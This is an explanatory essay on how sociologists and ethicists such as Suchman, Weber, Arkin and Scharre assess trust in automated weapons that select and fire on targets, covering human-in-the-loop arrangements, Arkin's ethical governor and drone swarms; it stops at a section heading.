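# Trust in automated weapons: what sociological studies of military AI say about delegating targeting and firing

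## What it means to trust a weapon with a decision

Trust in automated weapons, a topic in the sociology of artificial intelligence (AI), concerns how far people should depend on automated systems to select and fire on targets in war. Zheng Liu's *Sociological perspectives on artificial intelligence* (2021), a review of the field in the journal *Sociology Compass*, treats this question as a separate topic. The review introduces newcomers to the field, and Than (2021), in *Sociological Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, summarises its three categories. *Scientific AI* covers studies of AI as a research field, which examine who holds power in the laboratories and whose values developers build in. *Technical AI* treats AI as a family of tools and studies them one application at a time, from automation at work to self-driving vehicles and the algorithms that rank and sort people. *Cultural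 AI* covers AI as a social phenomenon, including the stories that different groups tell about it to advance their own plans.

Military systems fall under technical AI because the question of how much to trust them, and with which decisions, starts from a particular application in use. The main theoretical worry is the difference between an automated system and an autonomous one. A system can be very complicated without being autonomous. In Than's summary, the ethical problem is that "the machines are not accountable for their decisions."

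These three categories are a little too neat, since the people who have tried to answer the question work across all of them. "Sociological" is also a loose label for these writers. Anthony Elliott is a sociologist by training, according to his Adelaide University staff profile, *Anthony Elliott*, and his book *The Culture of AI* covers subjects from self-driving cars to military drones, according to the University of South Australia (2019). Patrick Crogan teaches digital cultures at the University of the West of England and works from the philosophy of technology. His university submitted his chapter *Visions of swarming robots* (2019) to the communication, cultural and media studies panel in Britain's national research assessment.

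Lucy Suchman is an anthropologist of technology who worked for twenty years as a researcher at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center before moving to Lancaster University, where *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024) lists her department as sociology. Her co-author Jutta Weber is a professor at Paderborn. *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (Bächle and Bareis, 2025) introduces Weber as a scholar of science and technology studies (STS), the social study of how people make and use scientific knowledge and technologies. Suchman and Weber take a side in the debate over automated weapons. The stated aim of their joint chapter, *Human–machine autonomies* (2016), is to strengthen the arguments against further automation of weapons, and Suchman belongs to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaigning body.

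### The steps of an attack

An attack is easier to think about as a sequence of steps: detect, identify, track, select, approve, fire and assess. Trust means something different at each step.

When a missile approaches a warship, the ship's radar *detects* a moving object. Software compares the object's speed, height and radar signature with stored patterns and *identifies* it as an anti-ship missile. The system *tracks* the missile by repeatedly calculating where it is and where it will be. The missile is then *selected* from everything on the screen as the object to shoot at. An officer *approves* the shot, either directly or through a setting the officer chose beforehand. The gun *fires*, and the crew or the software uses the radar picture to *assess* whether the threat is gone.

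Machines have long carried out all seven steps in this setting. The advocacy group ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists examples, including the Phalanx gun that defends ships at close range, the US Navy's Aegis combat system and the Army's Patriot air defence system. Under defined conditions, each can select and engage targets without a person pulling the trigger for every shot. Laurent Gisel, who heads the weapons unit of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), told the news agency AFP in November 2026 that the incoming missile is so fast that soldiers oversee the system rather than approve each strike (Head Topics, *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons*). He thought the risks there relatively limited, because the fight takes place on the high seas and the system can recognise the missiles' signatures.

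The same sequence is harder to carry out in a town where some of the people are fighters. Detection still mostly works, because a camera or an infrared sensor can pick out a human body. Tracking works too. Crogan cites the US Air Force pilot M. Shane Riza, whose account of his own aircraft shows that automation is already central to tracking, targeting and missile guidance. Identification is harder. In *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction*, a briefing for a UN expert meeting in Geneva, Suchman (2016) objects that sensors may find a human but cannot tell one kind of person from another, least of all when the fighters wear no uniform. Face or gait recognition helps only if the person is already in a database or fits a profile, and profiles produce false matches. Assessment is also harder, because a missile's disappearance from the radar screen shows that it is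 gone, but a collapsed house does not show who was inside.

Suchman regards selection as the critical step, drawing on a point from Mark Gubrud, another writer on autonomous weapons. Being a target is a status that commanders, or the weapon system they have activated, give to an object, whereas being a truck is a property of the object itself. Engineers can measure how often a classifier labels trucks correctly, but selecting a truck for attack is a further act, for which somebody needs a reason. Much of the argument about trust comes from confusing recognition with selection, so that people mistake accuracy in recognising objects for fitness to choose among them.

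The law of war's rule of distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at the former. Suchman and Weber start from the premise that killing in war is lawful only because this distinction is possible. The rule forbids weapons that users cannot aim at a lawful target or whose effects they cannot control. It also forbids any indiscriminate attack, whatever the weapon, so a missile precise enough to satisfy the rule as a weapon can still be used in an unlawful attack.

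Two features of the rule make it awkward to delegate to a weapon. The 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which sets out the rule, essentially defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant, so there is no list of visible marks to look for. A person's status can also change within minutes. Gisel gives the example of a combatant who surrenders or is wounded after a soldier has activated the weapon but before it fires. The law now protects that person, but the weapon may not detect the change. He has a similar worry about objects. Some loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target, dive onto enemy radars, which may stand on infrastructure that civilians also use.

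### Where the human stands

Military writers describe the human role by its position relative to a "loop", the cycle from finding a target to firing on it. With a human *in* the loop, the weapon engages only what a person has selected. A human *on* the loop watches a system that selects and fires by itself, and can stop it. With a human *out of* the loop, nobody intervenes once the weapon is active. The US Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapons, last updated in January 2023, defines lethal autonomous weapons by this last category. They are weapons that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator", as worded in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. According to the primer, such definitions depend on the operator's role and hardly at all on how sophisticated the technology is.

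Decision-support systems, by contrast, propose or rank targets for people, who then decide whether to attack. Qubit's *A Vöröskereszt szerint mielőbb szabályozni kell az autonóm fegyverek használatát* (2026), a Hungarian report that draws on the *Guardian*, mentions the Israeli army's use of AI to compile target lists in Gaza and the "last-mile" drones of the war in Ukraine, in which AI takes over the steering for the final approach. The army in Gaza used AI early in the process, to identify and select targets, whereas the drones use it later, for tracking and firing.

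| Arrangement | Who selects | Who approves | What the machine does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision support | Software proposes, a person chooses | A person | Sorts data and ranks candidates | AI-compiled target lists |
| Human in the loop | A person | A person | Guides the weapon to the chosen target | "Last-mile" drone |
| Human on the loop | The system | Nobody for each shot; a supervisor can stop it | Selects, tracks and fires | Warship missile defence |
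| Human out of the loop | The system | Nobody after activation | Selects, tracks and fires | Radar-hunting munition |

Decision support, in the first row, formally keeps a person in the loop for every attack, but this is less reassuring than it looks. An officer who passes each name on a list after a glance has approved the attacks without deciding much. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking, makes this more likely. A target list can also shape more killings than a drone that steers itself for the last few hundred metres. The distinction between autonomous weapons and decision support therefore shows who formally decides, but is only a rough guide to how much depends on the software.

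Official definitions of an autonomous weapon differ. *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the UN's group of governmental experts (GGE on LAWS), defines a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage" a target without human intervention. The Pentagon's directive leaves out "identify", while a bill in the U.S. Congress uses "identify, select, or engage". The difference matters when a soldier picks out a tank and a last-mile drone then flies itself into it. Under the UN and Pentagon wording, the drone is not an autonomous weapon, because a person selected the target. Read literally, the bill could cover it, because the drone engages the target alone. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) treats selection without a human as the core of the definition, which fits Suchman's view of where the difficulty lies.

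According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), countries meeting in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to spend two years developing an international instrument on autonomous weapons, but could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

### Automated and autonomous

Experts disagree about whether autonomous weapons exist. Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, says they have arguably been in service for decades and names Phalanx as an example. Gisel counts an older weapon, the anti-personnel mine. But Bareis and Bächle, in the introduction to their 2025 volume, call fully autonomous weapons beyond all human control largely "a conceptual possibility rather than an actual military reality."

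These writers use "autonomous" to mean different things, so their accounts can differ without any of them having the facts wrong. For Gisel and Saxon, a weapon is autonomous if no person intervenes between activation and attack. A mine qualifies, even though it contains no AI or computer, because it goes off under whoever steps on it. Bareis and Bächle use the word for something no longer under human control at all. They add that the label shapes how people imagine, build and regulate machines, rather than simply describing them.

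The Pentagon's roadmap for unmanned systems for 2011–2036, which Suchman quotes, uses "autonomous" in yet another sense. It contrasts an automatic system, which is fully programmed in advance and cannot choose its own path or goal, with an autonomous one, which pursues a goal in unpredictable situations. Suchman objects that this distinction overstates what the machine can do, because however flexible its behaviour, its designers must have specified unambiguously the conditions under which it should act. A soldier ordered not to fire on civilians, by contrast, has to interpret that rule when she sees a figure behind a wall at dusk, and a court can later ask her why she read it as she did. For Suchman, this ability to work out what a rule requires in a particular situation is what we mean when we call a person autonomous, and it is also why we can hold that person to account.

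Even if people have this capacity, they may not exercise it very often in combat. Crogan, following the French philosopher Bernard Stiegler, treats all human conduct as a mixture of reflection with habit, routine and reflex. Drill is meant to make soldiers act without deliberating. The relevant comparison is therefore between a largely automatic human process that somebody can sometimes interrupt to think and a machine process that may leave no room to do so.

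Suchman proposes a practical definition that avoids philosophical questions: autonomous systems are those in which the identification, selection and engagement of targets is fully automated. Under this definition, an autonomous weapon is a kind of automated system. An *automated system* carries out a task by set procedures once started, however complicated those procedures are. An *autonomous weapon*, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Phalanx in its automatic mode is both, while a target-ranking program is only an automated system.

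Suchman also insists that autonomy is a yes-or-no matter. Automation comes in degrees, but a weapon is autonomous or not depending on whether its design requires human control, by which she means the possibility of a deliberate judgement about whether the target is lawful. In the UN debate, this demand is called "meaningful human control". It is a stricter test than asking whether a human is "in" or "on" the loop. A supervisor with four seconds to press a stop button is on the loop, but it is hard to see how she could deliberate in that time. Ship defences would seem to fail this test, but Suchman sets aside defensive systems that respond to unambiguous signals from an uninhabited device posing an imminent threat. Her argument is about human targets and the buildings and vehicles that people occupy.

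### Trust and its relatives

Armed forces talk about trust as readily as sociologists do. The US Army War College's *Trusting AI* is a book about how the technology might fit into the Army's professional knowledge. But "trust" can mean an attitude, a behaviour or a property of the machine, and evidence about one of these is often treated as evidence about another.

*Trust* is willingness to depend on a system or an institution whose workings one cannot fully check. An operator who could verify every output in time would not need trust. *Reliance* is acting on the output, whether or not one trusts it. A sailor who thinks poorly of his ship's missile defence may still leave it in automatic mode because no human could react fast enough. He relies on the system without trusting it, and a count of how often crews switch it on would not distinguish him from someone who does trust it.

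*Trustworthiness* means the properties of a system, or of the institution behind it, that would justify trust. A system can be trustworthy without being trusted, as when a crew refuses a well-tested system because of a rumour about an accident on another ship. It is more dangerous when an analyst has full confidence in target-ranking software that is wrong far more often than anyone has told her. A survey of her attitudes would show high trust, but not whether the software deserves it.

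*Calibrated trust* is trust that matches how well the system performs in the conditions at hand. In a hypothetical example, a system correctly identifies 98 of every 100 aircraft over open water but only 80 of every 100 near a busy coast. An operator who expects two errors in every hundred is well calibrated in open water. If she keeps that expectation near the coast, she faces ten times as many errors as she expects, although the software is the same. More trust would have been a mistake, and distrusting the system everywhere would have deprived her of a good defence in open water.

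ARI wants certification before the military buys such systems, so that commanders and Congress can use the same test evidence to judge where a system deserves trust and where it will probably fail. This would make calibrated trust a procurement rule, but it assumes that the conditions of use will resemble the test conditions closely enough for the results to still apply. Lindsay (2023), in the *Texas National Security Review*, doubts that they often will. He argues that commercial AI succeeds with the help of favourable institutional circumstances that may be absent in war, and he expects armed forces to use AI mostly in the more orderly, institutionalised parts of their work. The ship in open water is a fairly orderly place, but the town is not, and an operator there may have no error rate to use in calibrating trust.

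## The case for trusting automated weapons within tested limits

Defenders of automated weapons mostly start with the orderly setting of a ship in open water and then extend their argument to other settings. They claim that for certain tasks, under conditions that engineers can describe and test, an automated system will do less harm than the people it replaces, or will do something no person could do in time. Few argue for trusting machines with war in general. They appeal to speed, consistency, precision and military necessity, and a reader can accept one of these arguments while rejecting the others.

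### Speed, and the precedent of ship defence

A missile flying at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, arrives 50 seconds after a ship's radar picks it up 15 kilometres away. An officer could probably approve one shot in that time. If eight missiles come together and she needs ten seconds to consider each, she needs 80 seconds, and the last ones hit before she has looked at them. Requiring a human decision for every shot would in practice leave the ship undefended against such an attack. The officer can instead decide earlier, by choosing when to switch the system to automatic and what kind of object it may fire at. The machine then applies her choice faster than she could.

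Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has made the most detailed ethical case for going further. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), he counts Phalanx, Patriot, anti-tank mines and loitering munitions among the autonomous weapons already in service. He thinks a ban would probably work no better than Pope Innocent II's 1139 ban on the crossbow, so governments should instead control how armed forces use the weapons.

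The air-defence precedent shows that armed forces will delegate the decision to fire, and that in some settings they have good reason to. It applies poorly to towns, where targets are harder to identify and a mistaken shot may kill a civilian, whereas an incoming missile has nobody aboard. Commanders who plan to strike a house usually choose the moment, so they can seldom cite time pressure as a reason to leave the choice to a machine. Aegis and Patriot, both air-defence systems, also operate where airliners and friendly aircraft fly, and both have been involved in fatal mistakes.

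The long service of automated weapons against missiles therefore supports trusting them to shoot at missiles, but extending that trust to attacks on people requires a separate argument specific to human targets.

### Consistency and the record of soldiers

Arkin has one. Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), does not claim that a robot could behave perfectly in battle. He claims that it could behave better than soldiers do, and his reasoning runs roughly as follows:

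1. Wars will continue, and armed forces will use autonomous robots in them.
2. Soldiers regularly break the laws of war, and training does not stop them.
3. Many violations come from fear, anger, revenge and the urge to survive, which engineers need not build into a machine.
4. For narrow missions, engineers can write the relevant law into software and give the machine good enough sensors to apply it.
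5. The right standard of comparison is what soldiers actually do.

If all this holds, robots would kill fewer civilians, and Arkin thinks there might even be a moral duty to use them.

His evidence about soldiers comes mainly from a 2006 report by the US Army Surgeon General's office on soldiers and Marines serving in Iraq. About 10% said they had mistreated non-combatants, by needlessly damaging property or by hitting or kicking someone, and 17% thought that troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents. Fifty-five per cent of the soldiers and 40% of the Marines agreed that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person. Most had received ethics training, but more than a quarter of each group had faced situations in which they did not know the right response. Those with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to mistreat non-combatants.

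A robot would not kill out of revenge or to protect its own life, and the second of these may be the best point in Arkin's favour. A soldier at a checkpoint who cannot tell whether an approaching car carries a bomb or a family risks his life by waiting. A robot can wait, and if the car does carry a bomb, the army loses equipment rather than a soldier. Arkin also hopes that robots working alongside soldiers would record violations, and that their presence alone might discourage some.

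But a remotely controlled robot can wait just as well, because its operator is nowhere near the car. Self-preservation is therefore a good argument for taking soldiers out of danger, but it has little bearing on who should decide to fire. Arkin would answer that remote operators have other human failings. He notes that abuses have occurred with Predator and Reaper drones under direct human control, and he worries that killing at a distance makes operators less aware that their targets are people.

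One of those failings is scenario fulfilment, in which people under stress fit new information to a story they already believe. Arkin cites it as a probable factor in the USS *Vincennes*' shooting down of an Iranian airliner in 1988. A program need not have this weakness. But the example is awkward for his argument, because the crew came to believe a false story while using Aegis, an advanced automated system that is part of the precedent.

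The comparison has three further problems. The survey measured real soldiers, while the robots are still only a research goal, so nobody has yet compared measured error rates for both. Much of the misconduct in the survey was beatings and vandalism, which a missile-armed aircraft would not commit anyway. Finally, the evidence of human misconduct comes from soldiers fighting an insurgency among civilians. Arkin says in the 2013 paper that ethical robots are not a short-term goal for that kind of war, and he places their eventual use in wars between states.

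Removing emotion from firing decisions may also remove a reluctance to kill that is worth keeping. Arkin himself cites S. L. A. Marshall's interviews with 400 American soldiers of the Second World War, which found that only 15% had fired at enemy positions in an engagement, although 80% had the chance. Historians have since questioned Marshall's figures. If the figures are even partly right, this reluctance is common among soldiers, and a machine without anger would lack it too. Consistency can also be dangerous because, unlike a single crime by an enraged soldier, a fault in a widely installed program can produce the same wrongful attack wherever the same conditions occur.

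### Precision

Guided bombs have made attacks much more precise in hitting the point the user aimed at, which is separate from choosing the right target. Arkin recalls that Human Rights Watch saw a moral imperative to use precision-guided munitions in cities, and he argues that the same reasoning should favour a robot that spares more civilians than soldiers do. He thinks the organisation is inconsistent in demanding a ban before research has settled whether such a robot is possible.

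The argument for letting automated weapons choose targets rests on sensors and computing. Arkin expects robots to carry radar that works through walls, along with acoustic and seismic sensors, and to combine information from many sources faster than a person could. Constant video surveillance of one place would also give more time for a decision. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst and former US Army Ranger, suggests in *Unleash the Swarm* (2015) that groups of robots could identify targets better by voting.

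Voting might reduce identification errors. Suppose each of three drones identifies a vehicle correctly nine times in ten, and their mistakes are independent. A majority vote is then right with probability 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972, so the error rate falls from 10% to under 3%. This improvement depends on the mistakes being independent. If all three drones run the same software and one decoy fools it, they all make the same mistake and voting doesn't help.

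Better sensors help less with Suchman's problem of telling fighters from other people. Wall-penetrating radar may reveal four people in a room that a commander believed was empty, but not who they are. The precision argument is therefore strong when the user already knows what the target is and wants to hit only that, and much weaker when the target's status is in doubt.

### How the ethical governor would work

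Arkin argued that software could apply the laws of war. With US Army funding, he and his students also designed a component called an ethical governor, named after the device James Watt used to keep steam engines within safe speeds. *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, Just Security's synopsis of Arkin's 2009 book, gives the governor's two starting rules. The robot may attack only if the rules of engagement, a force's orders about when it may or must fire, oblige it to, and only if the attack does not conflict with any law of war.

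The governor sits between the software that controls the robot's behaviour and the hardware that carries it out. Every proposal to use lethal force must pass through it, in these steps:

1. The control software proposes an attack, for instance on a group of people below an aircraft.
2. An evidence module turns sensor readings and map data into logical statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is near a cultural landmark". The sensors also supply a class for the target, combatant or non-combatant, with a degree of certainty. If the certainty falls below a threshold that people set before the mission, the robot may not attack.
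3. The governor compares these statements with its list of prohibitions. A single match blocks the attack.
4. It then looks for an obligation. If no active order requires an attack in this situation, it blocks the attack as well.
5. If the proposal survives, the governor searches the available weapons and release points for the combination that neutralises the target with the least expected harm to civilians and buildings. If every option does too much harm for the target's military importance, the robot holds fire.

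This robot would fire only if an order required it to, whereas a soldier may often shoot when the rules merely permit it. The prohibitions from the laws of war are stored in a long-term memory that nobody can change without special two-key permission, and the rules for a particular mission are stored separately. When the governor blocks an attack, it reports the reason to the operator and the planning software.

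The limit on harm depends on the target's military necessity, scored from 1 to 5. In the prototype, a score of 1 allowed no collateral damage, 2 allowed low damage, 3 and 4 allowed medium damage, and only 5 allowed high damage. The researchers invented these values for demonstration, along with the figures for each weapon's blast radius and effectiveness.

In one simulation of the prototype, an unmanned aircraft found enemy soldiers attending a funeral inside its assigned kill zone. The control software proposed an attack, but the governor blocked it because the cemetery fell under its rule on cultural property. In another simulation, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a parked taxi. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings. The taxi's occupants might still die, but the governor permitted that risk because the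 target's importance score allowed limited harm.

In the taxi scenario, the software makes some of the judgements and is given the others. It can search hundreds of release points more thoroughly than a hurried pilot, and it will not leave the hospital out of its calculations. But a person had to decide what the convoy was worth, and the legal question of proportionality, whether the expected military gain justifies the expected civilian harm, depends largely on that decision. The simulation also specified for the aircraft which people were enemy soldiers. Arkin and his colleagues stated that they were assuming accurate identification under uncertainty, which they believed would become possible. The governor also has a branch for enemies who have surrendered or are wounded, but it works only if the sensors can recognise surrender and injury.

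Given correct facts, a machine with this design can follow some legal rules very reliably, which answers the objection that nobody could make a machine follow them at all. The design doesn't show that the machine can establish those facts, and Arkin lists telling combatants from non-combatants among the "daunting problems" still ahead. He calls his own work baby steps and says that better-than-human conduct will come, "but not soon and not easily". He wants any such robots to work alongside soldiers in narrow, bounded situations, and he supported a moratorium on deployment until the technology met international standards. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, reported that it was unclear when, if ever, the Pentagon would use his system.

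### *The Coming Swarm*

Scharre came to the subject from military strategy. His report *Robotics on the Battlefield Part II: The Coming Swarm* (Scharre, 2014), written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, is about large groups of cooperating robots. He expects them to bring greater mass, coordination, intelligence and speed to the battlefield.

As he uses the word, a swarm's members adjust to one another, unlike a mere crowd of drones. Ants find the shortest path to food without any ant knowing the route. Each leaves a scent trail on the way home. Ants on the shorter path return sooner, so the scent there grows stronger and draws more ants. Robots could follow similarly simple rules, but people design a robot swarm and give it a task.

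A pilot on the ground can fly one drone, but flying a hundred that way would take a hundred pilots. Scharre therefore proposes that people supervise the mission while the machines manoeuvre and carry out tasks by themselves. His article *Commanding the Swarm*, part of a 2015 War on the Rocks series based on the report, describes several ways to coordinate the machines. A central planner might assign each robot its task, or "squad leader" programs might direct small groups. The robots might also vote, or react to their neighbours as birds in a flock do. The less centralised arrangements react faster and survive jamming better, but they make the swarm harder for a commander to predict. Scharre also suggests dividing the human work, so that one person monitors the condition of the vehicles, another sets goals and a third approves high-risk actions such as the use of force.

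The economic argument concerns the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what an attacker spends on a weapon with what a defender spends on stopping it. If a drone costs $50,000 and the missile that intercepts it costs $1 million, an attacker spends $5 million on 100 drones and the defender spends $100 million to shoot them all down. If the defending ship carries only 60 interceptors, 40 drones get through even if every interceptor hits. Scharre (2015), in *Robots at War and the Quality of Quantity*, argues that American forces are at a disadvantage in this exchange because they own a shrinking number of very expensive ships and aircraft. Between 2001 and 2008, the US Navy's base budget grew by 22% after inflation while its number of ships fell by 10%, and the Air Force's budget grew by 27% while its number of aircraft fell by 20%. He proposes adding many cheap machines that commanders can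 risk losing, including old Army vehicles converted into robots for tens of thousands of dollars each.

The Dupuy Institute's *Quantity Has A Quality All Its Own* (2018) records an exchange in which the analyst Shmuel Shmuel argued that anti-aircraft guns with modern computing could destroy swarms cheaply. Scharre partly agreed in a reply on Twitter. If a few cheap shells can stop a $50,000 drone, the advantage moves back to the defender.

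The cost argument also supports only limited automation. It is a case for using many machines, which need software to fly, navigate and keep formation, but not to select people to kill. The recommendations that CNAS (2014) announced with the report fit this narrower reading: experiments in controlling several vehicles at once, a study of low-cost swarming aircraft, amphibious robots for scouting and clearing mines from beaches, and swarms of boats to protect warships. Of these, only the boats might raise the question of software targeting people, since the fast attack craft they are meant to stop may have crews.

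Scharre warned that his own proposal could lead to "flash wars", in which automated forces on two sides react to each other in unpredictable ways and escalate before any political leader has made a decision. In a passage that Crogan quotes, he insists that people must stay in the loop for the most critical decisions, above all the use of force and any movement that might escalate a crisis. Crogan asks how supervisors could understand such a crisis in time to intervene. If a swarm finds 40 possible targets in two minutes, one person approving each attack has three seconds per target. Unless she slows the swarm down considerably, she will be approving attacks without considering the targets.

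The US Navy had just tested a swarm of small boats on the James River in Virginia when Freedberg (2014) reported, in *Naval Drones ‘Swarm,’ But Who Pulls The Trigger?*, that the Office of Naval Research admitted it had not yet addressed when to trust a robot to fire. The office's chief expected a full-scale operational demonstration within a year.

### Scharre's later qualifications

Scharre later gave the reservation more weight. In *The Human Element in Robotic Warfare* (2015), he called machine intelligence "brittle" because it can beat people at a narrow task but fail badly in circumstances its programmers didn't plan for. He expected machines to do best at fast, precise or repetitive work in fairly structured settings, and thought combat would always need human judgement. His model was a form of chess in which a human and a computer program play as a team.

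His most direct remark on trust comes in the same article. Even if self-driving cars were far safer than human drivers overall, he observes, they would sometimes crash where a person would not have, and people focus on those cases. Handing over control "requires trust, which is not easily given." He implies that the public judges machines too harshly. That reaction is more defensible in war, because a road-safety agency can count crashes over millions of miles on ordinary roads, while an army may face an opponent who deliberately looks for conditions in which its software fails.

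By 2018 Scharre, who had helped create the US military's guidelines on autonomous weapons, according to Carnegie Council's *Army of None* (2018), distinguished more sharply between narrow autonomy and weapons that plan and solve problems for themselves. *Once were warriors*, The Economist's review of his book *Army of None*, gives a fairly favourable account of narrow autonomy combined with human control. A squadron of drones working with a crewed aircraft might strike more precisely and analyse a situation faster than frightened or exhausted people could. Scharre considers the dangers and moral issues profound when weapons plan and solve problems for themselves. *Hyperwar*, an excerpt from his later book *Four Battlegrounds*, describes a possible "singularity" in warfare, a point at which combat moves too fast for people to follow. In 2014 he had treated greater speed mainly as an advantage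 to seize, but in this excerpt he treats it as a reason to fear losing control of the war.

### Necessity when opponents automate

If one side automates and gains even a modest advantage in speed, the other may conclude that it has to follow or lose. This argument from necessity does not depend on machines being kinder or more accurate than soldiers. Scharre (2015) testified to the US Senate Armed Services Committee that potential opponents were acquiring technologies that the United States had used in war but never faced. Much of the technology behind swarms is sold commercially, so rivals can buy it too.

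Recent wars have strengthened the part of this argument about numbers. A later War on the Rocks article describes an era of "precise mass", in which cheap uncrewed weapons are also accurate. It cites the Houthis in Yemen, whose attacks on Red Sea shipping with Iranian drone technology have cost shipping companies and the US Navy billions of dollars. It concludes that a military relying only on a few expensive systems will probably fail. The Pentagon operated about 11,000 unmanned aircraft in 2015 and now plans to field more than 300,000.

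Jamming is a better argument for autonomy than the number of drones in use. When electronic interference cuts the radio link, a drone is useless unless it has software that can finish the mission without its pilot. Large numbers alone do not require removing the human operator, since people remotely steer the estimated 200,000 drones that forces in Ukraine launch each month.

How much autonomy jamming justifies depends on what the drone does after it loses the link. It might fly home, continue towards a tank that its pilot had already selected, as the "last-mile" drones do, or search the area and choose its own target. Jamming is a strong reason for allowing the first two, which leave the selection with a person. It is also a military reason for allowing the third, but it doesn't show that the drone will choose lawfully.

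Necessity is thus a reason to rely on a system, but it doesn't make the system more trustworthy. It also works against the careful testing that makes the rest of the case attractive. Arkin wanted weapons introduced carefully and in stages, and ARI proposes certifying them, both of which would take time. A government that believes its rival is about to field a swarm will be tempted to cut the testing short.

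## Suchman and Weber: autonomy belongs to the arrangement of people and machines

Suchman and Weber open *Human–machine autonomies* by rejecting the argument that automation is necessary because rivals force it on each other. They see the automation of armed forces as the result of "world-making practices in which we need urgently to intervene". On this view, people in ministries, laboratories and arms companies keep choosing automation and could choose something else. By contrast, Ramez Naam, a former Microsoft developer, considered the Pentagon's campaign to take people out of unmanned systems inevitable, according to AFCEA, an American association for military communications and electronics. Jamming narrows the choice but doesn't dictate which steps of an attack an army automates.

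Most of the chapter is about what autonomy is. Suchman and Weber argue that neither a soldier nor a machine has it alone. What either can do depends on a *human-machine configuration*, a particular arrangement of people, devices, data and rules that together produce an action. People who argue over autonomous weapons tend instead to assume that a soldier has autonomy as an individual, and they dispute whether a machine could have enough of it. Suchman and Weber base their view on the history of two sciences, a reading of a Pentagon planning document and feminist theory.

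### Self-correcting guns and robots without maps

Suchman and Weber start from an idea of the person that they trace to the Enlightenment, in which an individual perceives the world, thinks, decides and then acts. Engineers trying to build intelligent machines inherited this idea, and two of their fields partly broke with it.

The earlier field is cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, which grew largely out of a wartime gunnery problem. A bomber flying at 100 metres a second covers two kilometres in the 20 seconds that a shell might need to reach it, so the gunner has to aim at where the aircraft will be. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), tried to build a machine that would predict that position. It projected the aircraft's recent track forward, compared the result with the aircraft's actual path, and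 used the error to correct itself. This cycle of acting, measuring the error and correcting is called *feedback*.

Wiener never got the device to predict more than a couple of seconds ahead, so it was no help to gunners, according to *Ontology of the Enemy*, an interview about the project in Cabinet. The officials who saw it still found it uncanny because it seemed to anticipate what the pilot meant to do.

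Feedback challenged the older picture of the self-directing individual because it explained purposeful behaviour without a mind. The purpose of hitting the bomber belongs to the whole loop of aircraft, tracking equipment and gun, not to any single part. Yet the officials reacted to the device as if it had intentions, although Wiener had supplied its goal. Suchman and Weber object that cybernetics questioned the self-directing individual and then reproduced it in the design of machines. Wiener later feared that people would start machines that worked too fast for anyone to interrupt.

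Behaviour-based robotics, which Rodney Brooks and others developed at MIT in the 1980s, went further. Earlier robots built a map of their surroundings, planned a route and then moved. A behaviour-based robot might have only three rules: turn away from anything close, otherwise wander, and head for a light if one is visible. Put it in a furnished room with a lamp and it will find its way round the chairs to the lamp, as though it had planned a route. The route comes from the rules, the sensors and the furniture together, without anyone having programmed it, and it changes if somebody moves the chairs.

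This is already close to Suchman and Weber's own view, since the robot's skill depends on its surroundings. But roboticists went on calling the machine autonomous, as if the skill were inside it, and left out the people who chose the rules and furnished the room. People still play a part when the robot learns its rules by trial and error, because somebody has to decide what counts as success. Leaving them out is harmless in a laboratory, but with a weapon it hides the people who decided what the machine would react to and encourages commanders to expect the same skill in a place that nobody has arranged.

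### The Pentagon's roadmap

Suchman and Weber illustrate this argument with the US Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap FY2013-2038* (2014), which sets out the department's technological vision for the next 25 years. In a passage they use as one of their chapter's two epigraphs, the department describes research as advancing from automatic systems that require human control towards "autonomous systems able to make decisions and react without human interaction", and promises to keep considering the implications carefully. This wording presents the research as advancing by itself while the department only considers the results, although the department pays for much of the research.

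The rest of the document has a similar structure. Its section on "autonomy and cognitive behavior" is a timetable running from the state of the technology in 2013–2017 through a middle period to a long-term future. The trade publication Airforce Technology summarised the idea as a drone that receives a mission goal and decides for itself how to achieve it. The roadmap was typical in this. *Between a Roomba and a Terminator* (2015), written by the think tank CNAS from a position much friendlier to robotics, observed that numerous Pentagon documents depicted uninhabited vehicles growing into "true robotic systems", and said it was unclear what that would mean for how armed forces fight.

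To describe a drone as pursuing a goal by a path it chooses is to apply the Enlightenment idea of the autonomous individual to a machine. Suchman makes a similar point by quoting the previous edition of the roadmap, which acknowledged that the unmanned systems of the day still involved a high degree of human interaction.

The roadmap itself supports the claim that automation is a matter of choice. The department gave three reasons for its approach: the usefulness of unmanned systems in recent wars, tight budgets, and a strategic shift towards Asia and the Pacific, where opponents might contest access. It wanted systems that needed fewer people to operate and support them. It also reported that proposed funding for developing and buying unmanned aircraft had dropped by 33.4% in a single year. Fiscal pressure caused this drop, which suggests that the technology's development depends on decisions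 about spending.

The roadmap's language is good evidence of how the department wanted people to imagine autonomy, but weaker evidence of what engineers were building. Officials write such documents partly to attract money and interest, and Airforce Technology quoted a remark that the roadmap was neither a budget nor a plan the armed services had to fund.

### Agency as an effect

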